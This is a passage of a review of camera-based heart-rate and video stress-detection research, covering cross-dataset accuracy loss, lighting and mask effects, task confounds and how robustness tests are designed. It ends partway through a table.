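In the first three rows, most of the error came from the range of heart rates in training, because changing only the speed removed it. The pulse is readable in the last two rows, since a network trained on DDPM had an error of only 3 to 4 bpm there, but no change of speed enabled the other two networks to read it. Something else about the interrogations, perhaps the talking and movement, was missing from those two networks' training data.

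The loss also depends on more than the two datasets. *Robust and Generalizable Heart Rate Estimation via Deep Learning for Remote Photoplethysmography* (2025) reports errors of only 1.29 to 1.63 bpm for three networks trained on PURE and tested on UBFC-rPPG, while Vance and colleagues had an error of 13.7 bpm without their remedy. *Uncertainty-quantified Pulse Signal Recovery from Facial Video using Regularized Stochastic Interpolants* (2026) reports poor results for the same pair, but an error of 1.73 bpm after training on a third dataset, MMSE-HR. It attributes this to the similarity between MMSE-HR and UBFC-rPPG, which both contain a lot of free movement. That may be true for its own model, but it can't explain why other networks trained on PURE did so well. The network, video preparation and scoring must matter a great deal.

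### The MCD-rPPG transfer table

Egorov and colleagues trained four networks on each of four datasets and tested each trained version on all four datasets. The table gives the heart-rate errors for three of the networks and three of the datasets.

| Method | Trained on | MCD-rPPG (bpm) | MMPD (bpm) | UBFC-rPPG (bpm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | no training | 3.80 | 15.36 | 1.17 |
| PhysFormer | UBFC-rPPG | 43.65 | 42.09 | 37.40 |
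| PhysFormer | MMPD | 13.57 | 22.67 | 8.79 |
| PhysFormer | MCD-rPPG | 4.08 | 22.61 | 1.27 |
| iBVPNet | UBFC-rPPG | 35.31 | 23.53 | 7.47 |
| iBVPNet | MMPD | 36.28 | 21.02 | 21.63 |
| iBVPNet | MCD-rPPG | 4.83 | 17.12 | 4.69 |
| The team's own network | UBFC-rPPG | 23.09 | 27.93 | 6.84 |
| The team's own network | MMPD | 7.58 | 15.26 | 2.39 |
| The team's own network | MCD-rPPG | 4.86 | 17.53 | 4.13 |

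PhysFormer trained on UBFC-rPPG already had an error of 37.40 bpm on that dataset, and moving to MCD-rPPG added only about 6 bpm. The training seems to have failed, possibly because 42 people were too few for this network and these settings. The team's own network and iBVPNet are better evidence that accuracy drops on a new dataset. Both worked moderately well on UBFC-rPPG, and their errors rose by 16 and 28 bpm respectively on MCD-rPPG.

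Errors of this size are worse than always guessing the average. Heart rates in MCD-rPPG average 92 bpm with a standard deviation of 18, so a program that always output 92 would be off by about 15 bpm. The team's software outputs the strongest frequency between 30 and 180 bpm, and picking a frequency at random from that range would give an error of about 39 bpm. After training on UBFC-rPPG, PhysFormer and iBVPNet were therefore about as accurate on MCD-rPPG as a random choice.

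Training on MCD-rPPG works well for UBFC-rPPG but not for MMPD, where the four networks had errors of 17 to 23 bpm. The change of dataset explains little of this error, because networks trained on MMPD did hardly better, at 15 to 23 bpm, and PhysFormer's error was almost identical in both cases. The phone videos in MMPD are hard, and POS also had an error of 15.36 bpm on them. However, Wei and colleagues reported an error of 7.65 bpm for a network trained and tested on MMPD, so the four networks missed some of the pulse signal in these videos.

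A pulse model that is accurate in one new setting can still fail in another. When Egorov and colleagues trained PhysFormer on the computer-generated faces in SCAMPS, its error was 0.40 bpm on other generated faces, 1.17 bpm on the real people in UBFC-rPPG and 46.38 bpm on MCD-rPPG.

### Why a formula sometimes transfers better

POS had the lowest error on MCD-rPPG of any method not trained on that dataset, because it has not learned a typical heart rate, background or camera from other videos. It applies the same few operations to every video. These operations rely on assumptions about how skin reflects light, which hold about as well in one evenly lit room as in another.

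Hand-built formulas can also be inaccurate, however. PBV, an older formula that looks for a fixed pattern of colour change, had errors of 15.37 bpm on MCD-rPPG and 30.27 bpm on UBFC-rPPG. POS is weak in changing light because its weights cancel a change in brightness only if all three colours change by the same proportion. Suppose a lamp makes a face 50 per cent brighter, but the camera records a rise of only 49.5 per cent in blue. The leftover half a per cent is about half as large as the pulse signal, and it appears each time the light changes.

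### Phones, browsers and a driving simulator

Liao and colleagues at Google tested their network in a laboratory and in everyday life. For the everyday test, 101 people used their own phones, 26 models in all, for about a week. After the owner unlocked the phone, it filmed their face for eight seconds, and a chest strap recorded their true heart rate.

The network gives a probability for every possible heart rate. The program reports a reading if the probabilities are concentrated on a few neighbouring rates, and discards the clip if they are spread out.

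| | Laboratory | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per person | 4.09 bpm | 4.58 bpm |
| Clips that gave a reading | 77.7% | 43.1% |

The network's error barely increased outside the laboratory, but its coverage, the share of recordings for which it gives an answer, fell. Coverage also differed sharply by skin tone, from 58 per cent of clips in the lightest group to 25 per cent in the darkest. Low coverage may not matter much for resting heart rate, because the program needs only 20 readings a day, and it produced a daily value on 74 per cent of days among people who had at least one. But missing more than half of the clips is a serious problem for detecting a few minutes of stress.

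Liao and colleagues had trained the network on nearly 125,000 everyday clips from 82 other people, so the everyday setting wasn't really new to it. They also used clips from another 48 people to decide when to discard a reading, and the phones recorded only while a face was visible. The study is good evidence that training on everyday video works for new people, but it doesn't show how well a network trained only in a laboratory would have done.

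Fewer measurements have been made in homes. Liao and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which people received tablets and used them mainly to watch videos at home. The system tested gave a reading for only 20 per cent of its recordings.

Finotti and colleagues tested the web-based route by recording their 18 volunteers through an online platform for psychology experiments. They relied on daylight at different hours and postponed a session if the room was too dark. The volunteers sat in a laboratory with the same model of webcam, so the study tests the browser and its video recording more than conditions in people's homes. In 95 per cent of cases the estimate should lie between 7.4 bpm below and 4.4 bpm above the true rate. *Accurate and Reliable Assessment of Heart Rate in Real-Life Clinical Settings* (Allado, Poussel and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier hospital study that measured 963 patients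 in ordinary light with a laptop webcam. The corresponding range was 18 bpm in either direction, three times as wide. These patients were older, many were ill, and the software was different, so the room is only one possible reason for the wider range.

Nešković and Miljković estimated pulse with an error of 1.92 bpm for 29 people in a driving simulator. However, they used an ECG to help choose which patch of the face to read, and a car doesn't have one. The light in the simulator was also steady, at about 743 lux, while light on a road rarely is.

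### Adapting to a new room with HOT

The network can adapt to a new room if someone can film there before the system is used. In *HOT* (harmonic-constrained optimal transport), Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs video from the new setting but no pulse readings. It makes a copy of each training clip that looks more like the new room, rather than matching people's pulses between datasets, and trains the network to treat the original and the copy alike.

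1. The software takes a labelled training clip and one frame from the new room. It splits each picture into coarse patterns, such as overall colour and broad shading, and fine ones, such as edges.
2. It replaces the strength of the coarsest patterns in every training frame with their strength in the new room's frame. The position of each pattern stays the same, so the face remains recognisable but takes on the new room's colour and lighting.
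3. The pulse network processes both clips and produces a list of numbers for each moment, $z_i$ for the original and $\tilde z_j$ for the copy.
4. Around each moment, the software finds the strongest rhythm between 0.7 and 4 cycles per second. It then divides the energy at twice that frequency by the energy at the frequency itself. A pulse wave has a sharp rise and a slower fall, so it contains some energy at double its basic rhythm, called a harmonic. The ratio, $r_i$ or $\tilde r_j$, is a rough measure of the wave's shape.
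5. The cost of matching moment $i$ with moment $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(z_i, \tilde z_j) + 0.3\,|r_i - \tilde r_j|$$

which is low if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and the harmonic ratios agree.

6. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match all the moments at once. Every moment has the same weight and must pass all of it on. With two moments in each clip, matching costs of 0.1 and 0.2 in the original order and 0.6 and 0.5 in the swapped order would give totals of 0.15 and 0.55, so the software keeps the original order.
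7. Training minimises $L = L_{\text{pulse}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{HOT}}$. The first part penalises a poor match with the contact sensor and uses only the original clips. The second is the total matching cost.

Step 2 can weaken the pulse signal, a problem that Nguyen and colleagues don't discuss because they argue that the pulse stays intact. A pulse changes the colour of a large area. If one frame from the new room serves for a whole clip, as their formula implies, every frame of the copy has the same average colour. When skin fills 60 per cent of an evenly bright picture, a heartbeat that darkens the skin by 1 per cent lowers the average by 0.6 per cent. Restoring the average leaves the skin only 0.4 per cent darker and makes the background 0.6 per cent brighter. This doesn't undermine the results, because the network still learns the pulse from the original clips, but HOT may help mainly by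 discouraging the network from relying on overall colour.

The team used 30 per cent of each new dataset as unlabelled video and tested on the other 70 per cent. HOT lowered the error in all 24 combinations of network and datasets.

| Network | Trained on → tested on | Without HOT (bpm) | With HOT (bpm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysNet | PURE → UBFC-rPPG | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| PhysNet | UBFC-rPPG → PURE | 7.87 | 5.38 |
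| PhysNet | PURE → MMPD | 16.06 | 12.87 |
| PhysNet | UBFC-rPPG → MMPD | 11.25 | 10.36 |
| PhysFormer | UBFC-rPPG → MMPD | 18.29 | 15.08 |
| EfficientPhys | UBFC-rPPG → MMPD | 16.94 | 13.02 |

The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is modest on MMPD, where help is needed most. The best error there was still above 10 bpm, and the correlation with the true heart rate never exceeded 0.38. Training PhysNet on UBFC-rPPG instead of PURE lowered its error on MMPD by 4.8 bpm, more than HOT did with either training set. The gains are probably also slightly inflated, because the team chose the share of coarse patterns to replace by comparing errors on the new datasets, then reported the errors from the best setting as PhysNet's results.

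HOT adds 11 per cent to the training time but doesn't slow the model in use. It suits a camera fixed in one office, where a few days of unlabelled video are easy to collect. A phone app's users move from place to place, so its model has to generalise, meaning that it must work in rooms from which the developers have no video. Changing the speed of training videos helps with this because it requires nothing from the new room. HOT's results cover only adaptation, and Nguyen and colleagues report no test of an adapted network in a third setting.

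### Room, people or camera?

Moving from one public dataset to another changes the room, the people and the camera together, so the transfer tables can't show which of these changes reduced accuracy. A better test keeps the people and camera the same and changes one feature of the room. *Exploring Remote Physiological Signal Measurement under Dynamic Lighting Conditions at Night* does this with lighting.

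The team filmed 98 people aged 18 to 30 in a blacked-out booth, with a webcam 1 metre away and a desk lamp 2.5 metres away. The lamp stayed constant, changed in brightness, moved from side to side, or changed in brightness while moving, and the light on the face ranged from 10 to 100 lux. Each person sat through all four conditions at rest and again after exercise. The team compared three formulas (POS, CHROM and ICA) with three networks (EfficientPhys, PhysNet and PhysFormer).

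| Method | Trained on | Steady lamp (bpm) | Lamp changing and moving (bpm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS | no training | 8.04 | 19.19 |
| CHROM | no training | 11.10 | 19.21 |
| ICA | no training | 9.26 | 29.85 |
| PhysFormer | UBFC-rPPG | 3.94 | 14.61 |
| PhysFormer | night recordings, steady lamp only | – | 15.60 |
| PhysFormer | night recordings | 1.28 | 5.34 |

The formulas lost their advantage here. Even PhysFormer trained in another laboratory was more accurate than POS in both conditions.

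The last two rows let us divide the loss by cause. PhysFormer's error was 1.28 bpm under the steady lamp and 15.60 bpm under the changing, moving lamp when it hadn't been trained on such light, a rise of about 14 bpm. Training it on night recordings with such light reduced the error to 5.34 bpm. So roughly 10 of the 14 bpm came from unfamiliar light, and the other 4 from video that was harder to read even after training. The split is approximate because the team don't state whether the same people appeared in both training and testing.

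Changing light affected this network far more than different people and equipment did. Under the steady lamp, the version trained on UBFC-rPPG had an error only 2.7 bpm higher than the version trained in the booth under steady light, although the people, camera and light level all differed. When the lamp changed and moved, the UBFC-rPPG version did slightly better than the booth version.

The team evened out the brightness of the videos before the network processed them. Without this step, the network's error under the steady lamp was 6.67 bpm instead of 3.94. New people, new equipment and dim light together therefore add closer to 5 bpm to the error of a network without that correction.

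The effect of heart rate is harder to separate from other factors. The error of POS rose from 11.02 bpm at rest to 18.09 bpm after exercise, even though POS isn't trained and so can't have learned to expect slow heart rates. Some of the added error must come from the videos themselves, perhaps because people breathe harder and move more after exercise. Acharya and colleagues also filmed the same people at slow and fast heart rates and in bright and dim light. Some of their networks worked well in dim light but poorly at fast heart rates, and networks were less accurate when their training data lacked either condition.

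These experiments isolate the effect of light and, less cleanly, of heart rate, but not of background, lamp colour or compression, which stayed fixed within each study. None of the studies filmed the same people with the same camera in two rooms, so how much accuracy a model loses in total when it moves to a new room is still unknown.

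## Do stress and emotion models survive covered faces and new situations?

Models that infer emotion from ordinary video can work fairly well on covered faces if they are trained on covered faces and the video shows the rest of the body. Kegkeroglou, Filntisis and Maragos (2023), in *Medical Face Masks and Emotion Recognition from the Body*, drew masks onto footage of children, which lowered a recognition score from 0.769 to 0.733. Adding the body and the timing of movements raised it to 0.768. Models work less well in new situations. Bruin, Stuldreher and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of arousal and valence from facial expressions and physiological responses*, distinguished people who felt stirred up from people who felt calm with up to 84 per cent accuracy within one task, but only 61 to 74 per cent when they pooled several tasks.

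### Why these models fail differently from pulse models

The same pulse is present in skin all over the face, so a pulse model can still use the forehead when the cheeks are covered. But stress software often describes a face by its action units, a numbered list of movements such as raising the cheeks (6) or pulling up the corners of the lips (12). A medical mask hides the lips and much of the cheeks, and the forehead doesn't show whether the person is smiling.

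Speaking uses the same muscles as facial expressions. Talking interferes with both pulse and stress models, but it can also mislead a stress model because lips stretched to form a vowel can look like lips stretched in fear.

The link between movement and stress may also change with the situation. Müller (2024), in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Acute Psychosocial Stress from Digital Biomarkers*, found that people kept their heads stiller in a stressful test than in a friendly version of it. Valergaki and colleagues cite an earlier study that found more head movement under stress. A model trained on people who move more under stress might classify someone who stays still from nerves as calm. Pulse models don't have this problem, because blood absorbs green light whatever the person is doing.

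### Children with masks drawn on

Kegkeroglou and colleagues used EmoReact, a set of 1,102 videos of 63 children aged 4 to 14 discussing various topics for a YouTube channel. Each video has one or more of eight labels, such as curiosity, happiness and fear. The team's software traced the jaw and nose in each frame and filled the area between them to imitate a mask.

Their network predicts emotions from each of several short stretches of a video and averages the predictions. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), roughly the chance that the network ranks a video with a given emotion above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results with three stretches per video.

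| What the network received | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.769 | 0.733 |
| Whole body in one picture | 0.759 | 0.758 |
| Face and body separately, scores averaged | not reported | 0.764 |
| The same, with information shared between neighbouring frames | not reported | 0.768 |

With the face blacked out, predictions from the body scored 0.736, about the same as predictions from the masked face. Averaging the two predicted scores worked because their errors partly differ. Taking the higher of the two predicted scores lowered the result to 0.724, perhaps because one confident false alarm then outweighs a correct negative.

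Kegkeroglou and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that they almost fully overcame the loss, because they compare their best system on masked children with a simpler one on unmasked children. The best system might also have scored higher without the mask. The whole-body network's score barely dropped with the mask, but it had been slightly lower than the face network's to begin with, possibly because the face was too small in the picture for the mouth to help much.

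The loss of 0.036 from the face alone is probably also smaller than an existing system's would be. The team seem to have trained separate networks on masked videos, since their attention maps show a network that had learned to ignore the mask. If a network were trained only on bare faces, the mask would introduce an unfamiliar object as well as hide facial muscles.

The masked whole body gave much better results than the masked face for fear, but worse results for excitement and frustration. The scores in the table also give more weight to common emotions. When each emotion counted equally, the unmasked face scored only 0.698 and the best masked system 0.696, so the rarer emotions were hard to recognise with or without a mask.

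*Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025) sets a harder test for vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. Its software finds the faces in a photograph and paints over them entirely to make the model rely on the body. Covering only the eyes or mouth would be unreliable, since many of the photographs show people from the side or far away. The model may still get clues from faces the software misses and from the background, where a birthday cake may suggest happiness whatever the body is doing.

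### One model for several kinds of stress

Bruin and colleagues, mostly at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested 51 adults and analysed data from 49. Everyone watched a relaxing film, took a timed test of knowledge and reasoning, waited to sing a song, spoke about a moral dilemma, and watched a suspenseful film with sudden loud noises. The test, singing and speaking tasks each had a calm version. The calm test, for example, had the same number of questions, but they only gave instructions such as to wait 15 seconds and choose the second answer.

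After each part, people rated their arousal (how stirred up they felt) and valence (how pleasant their feelings were) from 0 to 10. The model predicted whether each rating was above 5, using 65 numbers from the video, which covered gaze, head pose and action units, and 44 numbers from heartbeat and sweat sensors.

| Data | Arousal accuracy | Valence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One condition, video and sensors | up to 84% | up to 82% |
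| Several tasks pooled, video and sensors | 61–74% | 60–74% |
| All conditions pooled, video alone | about 60% | about 60% |

The 84 per cent result comes from people who were waiting to sing. They were all doing the same thing, so the model must have used differences between people who felt stirred up and people who didn't. It is also the best result from more than a dozen models, so it is somewhat inflated.

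The pooled models did worse even though they had more recordings to learn from, which suggests that a tense face looks different in different tasks. Consistent with this, most features that separated high from low ratings in one task did not do so in the others, although with 109 features some of these effects will be due to chance.

Pooling also gave the arousal models a shortcut. Fewer than ten people reported high arousal during the relaxing film or the easy questions, so a model could usually be right by recognising those two conditions and predicting low arousal. Even with this shortcut available, accuracy from video alone was only about 60 per cent.

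Bruin and colleagues did not test a new situation, because every task used to test a pooled model also appeared in that model's training data. They held out five people for a final test. Three pooled arousal models beat chance on it, with accuracies of 68 to 85 per cent, and the other arousal models did not, but five people are too few to show much. A direct test of transfer would train models on the question and speaking tasks and test them on the singing task. Other researchers could run it because the data are public.

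Three selection psychologists also rated the videos, and their arousal ratings were no better than chance. They saw only ten seconds of each recording, without sound, while the models used one to several minutes. The result therefore doesn't show that software reads faces better than people do.

### Learning the task instead of stress

When recordings are labelled as stressed or calm according to the task people were doing, a model can score well without detecting stress. For example, if everyone in the "stressed" recordings gives a speech and everyone in the "calm" recordings sits in silence, a program that only detects a moving mouth would be right every time. In an office, it would report stress whenever someone chatted with a colleague and miss anyone who worried in silence.

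Testing on new people can't show whether a model detects stress or only the speech that comes with a stressful task, because the new people do the same tasks as those in the training set. Adding a calm version of the same task can show this. If people also speak when they are calm, a model that only detects mouth movement drops to 50 per cent accuracy. Another check is to leave one task out of training and test on it, provided that the new task doesn't offer the same shortcut.

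Müller's thesis at the university in Erlangen used the first control. Forty-four people took the Trier Social Stress Test, which here consisted of an interview and mental arithmetic, and a friendly version with the same two parts. They took them on consecutive days in random order. Heart rate and the stress hormone cortisol were higher in the stressful version, which confirms that it was more stressful than the friendly one.

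Müller's best classifier used facial expression, head movement and gaze to identify the version with 73.7 per cent accuracy. Müller contrasts this with a system by Zhang and colleagues that reached 85 per cent, but that system distinguished people who answered questions from people who watched a neutral video. The difference of about 11 points is roughly what we would expect if talking had helped Zhang's system, though the people and methods also differed.

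The classifier was right in 83 per cent of the women's recordings but only 61 per cent of the men's, which is not far from guessing. The friendly and stressful interviews may also differ in more than stress, because people smile back at a friendly panel, and smiling was one of the strongest cues in the interview.

The driving study by Valergaki and colleagues, which counted drivers as stressed when they were texting, lacks such a control. Its face model had an AUC of 0.908, while a model combining heart rate, breathing and sweating around the nose had an AUC of 0.527, hardly better than guessing. If the face model detected stress, one might expect these bodily signs to do better. They changed clearly during texting on average across drivers, but they may vary too much from person to person for a classifier to use.

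The mouth, jaw and head pose contributed strongly to the face model, which the team tested only on new people in the same simulator. The dataset also contains drives with mental and emotional distractions. Testing the texting model on those drives would show how much of its accuracy depends on texting.

### When a wrong pulse reaches the stress classifier

A faster pulse is a plausible sign of stress that doesn't depend on facial expression, so Müller also gave the classifier a heart rate estimated from the same videos. The estimates came from the pulse network TS-CAN, which was trained on UBFC-rPPG and was therefore working in a new setting, whereas the stress classifier was trained and tested on data from the same experiment.

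| Part | Pulse error, stressful version (bpm) | Pulse error, friendly version (bpm) | Stress accuracy without pulse | Stress accuracy with pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 14.7 | 11.4 | – | – |
| Interview | 21.4 | 17.0 | 72.3% | unchanged |
| Arithmetic | 18.4 | 15.3 | 73.5% | 77.3% |
| Interview and arithmetic | – | – | 73.7% | 73.3% |

The errors were largest in the interview, where people talked and moved most. They were also larger in the stressful version of every part, although people moved less. Faster heart rates are a likely reason, as the network was trained on a small dataset and tended to underestimate heart rates.

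An error of this size need not ruin a stress estimate, because the classifier uses an average over several minutes and random errors partly cancel. What matters is whether the difference between stressed and calm people survives. If stress raises the heart rate by $\Delta$, people's heart rates vary by $\sigma$, and the averaged estimates still have an independent error with a spread of $\varepsilon$, the separation between the two groups is

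$$d = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}}$$

In an invented example, stress adds 10 bpm and people differ by 15 bpm. With a perfect sensor, $d$ is 0.67, and the best single cut-off would classify about 63 per cent of people correctly if both groups follow a bell curve. With a remaining error of 20 bpm, $d$ falls to 0.4 and the accuracy to 58 per cent. Even a perfect pulse reading is therefore only modest evidence of stress here, and camera error removes a good part of that evidence. A network that underestimates fast pulses makes this worse by shrinking $\Delta$.

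The ECG showed a higher heart rate in the stressful version of all three parts, but the camera estimates showed it only in the pause and the arithmetic, not in the interview. So adding the pulse did not change the interview results. Müller also lists average estimates of 103 and 94 bpm for the two interviews, which is hard to reconcile with finding no difference, unless these figures came from the ECG.

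Adding the pulse improved the best result in the arithmetic part only slightly, from 55 to 58 correct out of 75 recordings, and the two results came from different types of classifier. A nearest-neighbour method, which compares each recording with the most similar ones in training, improved from 70.7 to 77.3 per cent with the pulse, while a support vector machine, the best method without it, fell from 73.5 to 70.7 per cent. Averaged over all six types that Müller tried, accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points. For the interview and arithmetic together, the best classifier got 55 of 75 right with or without the pulse.

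Müller concludes that the estimated pulse made the models more robust, partly because it was among the features that most influenced their predictions. But a feature can strongly influence a model's predictions without making them more accurate. The pulse estimate might also partly reflect movement, since movement distorts it and people moved less under stress.

### Ignoring the mouth during speech

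Rafiqan, Setiawan and Sardjono (2026), in *A Computer Vision Approach for Non-contact Psychophysiological Assessment*, tried to solve the speech problem by switching features. Their software measures how far the mouth is open by dividing its height by its width. If the mouth is open and moving over a run of frames, the software classifies the person as speaking and uses seven features, including eye opening, head tilt and forehead wrinkles. When the person is silent, it also uses mouth opening and jaw clenching.

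With 71 people, the switch raised the F1 score from 78.92 to 83.16 per cent. Choosing features based on speech added 2.80 points, and tuning the speech detector's thresholds added the rest. The paper gives two very different pairs of thresholds (0.35 and 0.02, then 0.015 and 0.008), so it is unclear which pair produced the result.

The gain might come from detecting speech rather than from measuring stress better. People read a neutral story in the "low stress" phase, prepared and gave a talk and did arithmetic in the "medium" phase, and did harder mental tasks in the "high" phase, so the amount of speech probably differed between phases. If the software leaves the two mouth features blank whenever someone speaks, the classifier can use the blanks to help guess the phase. Blanking these features at random moments instead, equally often in every phase, would show how much of the gain comes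 from this.

The phases also came in a fixed order, so a model could identify them from tiredness or a gradual change in posture. Rafiqan and colleagues filmed a 13-minute recovery phase at the end but excluded it from the classification. Including it would have helped show whether a model had learned to detect stress or just the passage of time, because predicted stress should fall during recovery only if the model detects stress. The team tested on new people, but only in the same laboratory procedure.

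### Whole videos and body pose

Many stress models classify clips of a few seconds, so they may miss slower changes. Gkikas, Arzate Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *UNWIND*, gave their network a whole two-minute recording at once. The software stacks the frames as if they were extra colour channels of a single picture, so 3,600 frames with three channels each become one picture with 10,800 channels. The network then compares all the moments in the recording at each position in the picture.

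The dataset contains 58 adults and 11 tasks, and the task determines the stress label. It has better controls than a comparison of speaking with silence, because each stressful part comes with at least one calm task. For example, people watched a relaxing video as well as disturbing ones, and read a text before a difficult colour-naming test. But Gkikas and colleagues don't report accuracy for individual tasks, so it is unclear whether the network confused calm speech with stress.

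The network was 70.02 per cent accurate on 12 people it had not trained on when it used every 15th frame, the best result of seven versions tested on those people. The version that did best on the separate validation group used every 20th frame and was 66.38 per cent accurate on the same 12 people, which is a fairer estimate for new people. Using all the frames gave 69.73 per cent, so there is no clear sign that more frames help.

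When the team instead left each person out of training in turn, the average accuracy was 80.04 per cent. More training data may explain part of the increase, but the team don't say why it was so large. Neither test included a new task or room. A whole-video model may even learn the task more easily, because it can use when people start to speak or react to a scheduled event.

Body pose could help when the face is covered. *Using Skeleton Detection to Identify Stress-Induced Changes in Human Movement Patterns* (Klumbys, 2026) combined about 94 measures of posture with 41 of the face. The best models had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 60 per cent on SWELL-KW, a dataset of office work, and 74 per cent on StressID, a dataset of shorter laboratory tasks, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

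Results on SWELL-KW depended heavily on the definition of stress. They were close to chance when Klumbys counted only one of the work conditions as stressful, and much better when two counted. This doesn't prove that the second definition is better, since some measures, such as the F1 score, rise simply when more of the data count as stressed.

Klumbys converted both datasets to nearly the same set of features but trained and tested on each one separately, always testing on people who were not in the training data. Training on the office workers and testing on the laboratory volunteers would have taken little extra work and tested the model in a new setting.

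Klumbys tested the system outside the laboratory by running it at a workplace for two days, alongside a smartwatch that gave its own stress score. The thesis reports that the two stress scores broadly rose and fell together, but gives no accuracy or correlation. The video record also had gaps when the person moved a lot or turned away. Agreement with the watch would be limited evidence anyway, because the watch's score depends on movement as well as heart rate variability.

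In a simpler demonstration in the thesis, someone posed for the camera, first relaxed and then with a very tense face and body. The model's estimated probability of stress was 11.5 per cent for the relaxed pose and 89.6 per cent for the tense one. Because the tension was acted, the result shows that the model responds to posture and expression, and that a person can raise the score without being stressed. Klumbys instead takes the result as a sign that the model works.

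## How should loss of accuracy be measured?

In a convincing test of robustness, researchers film the same people under the easy and the hard condition, keep those people out of the training data, and vary distance, angle and room separately. They report the error in both conditions, the coverage (how often the system gives an answer) and the error of a program that always guesses the average heart rate. Most of the studies described so far lack at least one of these.

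### Which people and conditions to hold out

A person-disjoint split stops a network from scoring well by recognising people from training, if the team divides the people before cutting up the recordings. Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography*, used 77 people whom their laboratory had filmed in eight conditions, including three light levels, speaking, head turning and cycling. They assigned 65 people to training and 12 to testing before sorting the recordings by condition.

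Chen and Nordling trained a separate network for each condition and tested it on that same condition, so their results show how hard each condition is for a network that has already learned it. To support a claim about unfamiliar distances, a team has to leave a whole distance out of training, for example by training at 1 and 2 metres and testing at 3. Claims about unfamiliar angles or rooms require leaving out a whole angle or room in the same way.

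Training a second network on the same amount of video, drawn from all three distances, then helps to show how much accuracy is lost because a distance is new to the network and how much because the video is harder to analyse, as in the night recordings with a moving lamp.

The team also needs a third group of people for choosing settings. Liao and colleagues tried 400 combinations of settings for their phone-based network and chose the best five versions using people who were not in the final test. *Quality and Similarity Indicators for Video-Based Heart Rate and Respiratory Rate Fusion* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without such a group, a gain measured on the people used for tuning may not hold for new people. The researchers, at the University of Oulu in Finland, combined the estimates of several methods and gave more weight to those with a cleaner signal. They tuned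 the weighting on five people, for whom it lowered the heart-rate error by 11.2 per cent and the breathing-rate error by 4.1 per cent compared with a plain average. On 75 new people, the heart-rate error was still 10.9 per cent lower, but the breathing-rate error was 2.6 per cent higher.

Filming the same people in both conditions saves a great many volunteers. Suppose people's average errors have a spread of 4 bpm, and people who are hard to read nearby also tend to be hard to read far away, with a correlation of 0.7. With 20 people filmed at both distances, the standard error of the difference is

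$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4^2 \times (1-0.7)}{20}} = 0.69 \text{ bpm}$$

With different people at each distance, the team would need 67 in each group to be as precise.

### Two distances, two angles and two rooms

When all the conditions change at once, as in ThermaStrain's one-man workplace trial, nobody can tell which change affected accuracy. A crossed design tests every combination of conditions, so two distances, two angles and two rooms require eight tests. The errors below, in bpm, are invented.

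| | Front, room A | Side, room A | Front, room B | Side, room B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 metres | 2.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 9.5 |

The error rises from 2.0 bpm in the easiest combination to 9.5 bpm in the hardest, a loss of 7.5 bpm. Room B adds only 1.0 bpm wherever the camera stands, but a team that compared just these two combinations might blame the room for the loss. Distance alone adds 0.5 bpm and the side view alone adds 2.0 bpm, so the three separate effects total 3.5 bpm. The other 4.0 bpm appear only when the camera is both far away and at the side, perhaps because the face detector fails on small faces in profile. Changing one factor at a time from the easiest combination would miss this interaction and predict an error of 5.5 bpm for the hardest.

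Four identical cameras can film both distances and both angles at once, so each person needs only one session per room. Half of the people should start in room B, because they may relax or tire during the day. For a stress model, each session also needs a stressful and a calm version of the same task. Otherwise, the model may only be detecting which task the person is doing.

A study done in two rooms has a sample of only two rooms, however many people take part. Testing a hundred more volunteers would give a more precise estimate of the difference in accuracy between those rooms, but would add little information about accuracy in a third room.

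### The same clock and the same reference

The length of the window over which software measures heart rate also affects the error. *Remote Photoplethysmography* (Mironenko, Kalinin and colleagues, 2020) lists 14 papers that compared pulse methods without accounting for window length. If one method gives a rate for every 4 seconds and another for every 20, their ranking may depend on which window the researchers used for the reference sensor. A comparison between near and far camera distances is fair only if the windows match.

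The reference heart rate can have a larger error than the accuracy loss being measured. The Oulu team calculated heart rates from contact sensors in ten-second windows and compared them with an independent rate measured over 30 seconds. When they timed the beats, the average difference was 1.17 bpm. When they picked the strongest frequency in the same signals, it was 4.5 to 5.7 bpm, around three times the 1.5 bpm that a side camera added to the error in the recordings by Oppelt and colleagues.

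Using the same calculation for both the camera and the reference tends to understate the error, because the two results often share the same mistakes. In the Oulu team's breathing data, this understated the error by up to 1.2 breaths per minute.

### What a black patch misses

Drawing a black patch on a finished video is an easy, well-controlled way to test occlusion. The covered and uncovered versions contain the same heartbeats, movements and light, so they differ only in how much skin is visible. The test therefore misses any other effects of a real mask or hand, such as changes in movement or light.

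A real hand casts a moving shadow on the skin beside it. A red scarf reflects red light onto the chin. A white mask may cause a camera with automatic exposure to darken the whole picture, including the forehead. Cloth shifts with the jaw and with each breath. People also behave differently when something covers their face, for instance by tilting their head to rest it on a hand.

Landmark errors are easy to miss in a synthetic test because many teams, including Xiao and colleagues, locate the face or body before covering parts of it.

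A better test would be to film each person with and without a real mask, then draw a patch of the same shape as the mask on the video without it. Suppose the results were as follows.

| Video | Error (bpm) |
|---|---|
| Uncovered face | 2.0 |
| Patch, with landmarks from the uncovered face | 3.0 |
| Patch, with landmarks located after drawing it | 5.0 |
| Real mask | 7.0 |

Lost skin would then account for 1 bpm of the increase, landmark errors for 2, and everything else about the mask for another 2.

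A black patch can be the harsher test, because a network may perform worse with pure black than with a pale mask, as EfficientPhys did. The loss of accuracy from a real covering could therefore be larger or smaller than a synthetic test shows.

### Why a ratio needs the error beside it

Researchers often summarise robustness with a degradation ratio (hard error divided by easy error). Here is how two invented models compare.

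| | Easy (bpm) | Hard (bpm) | Added error (bpm) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
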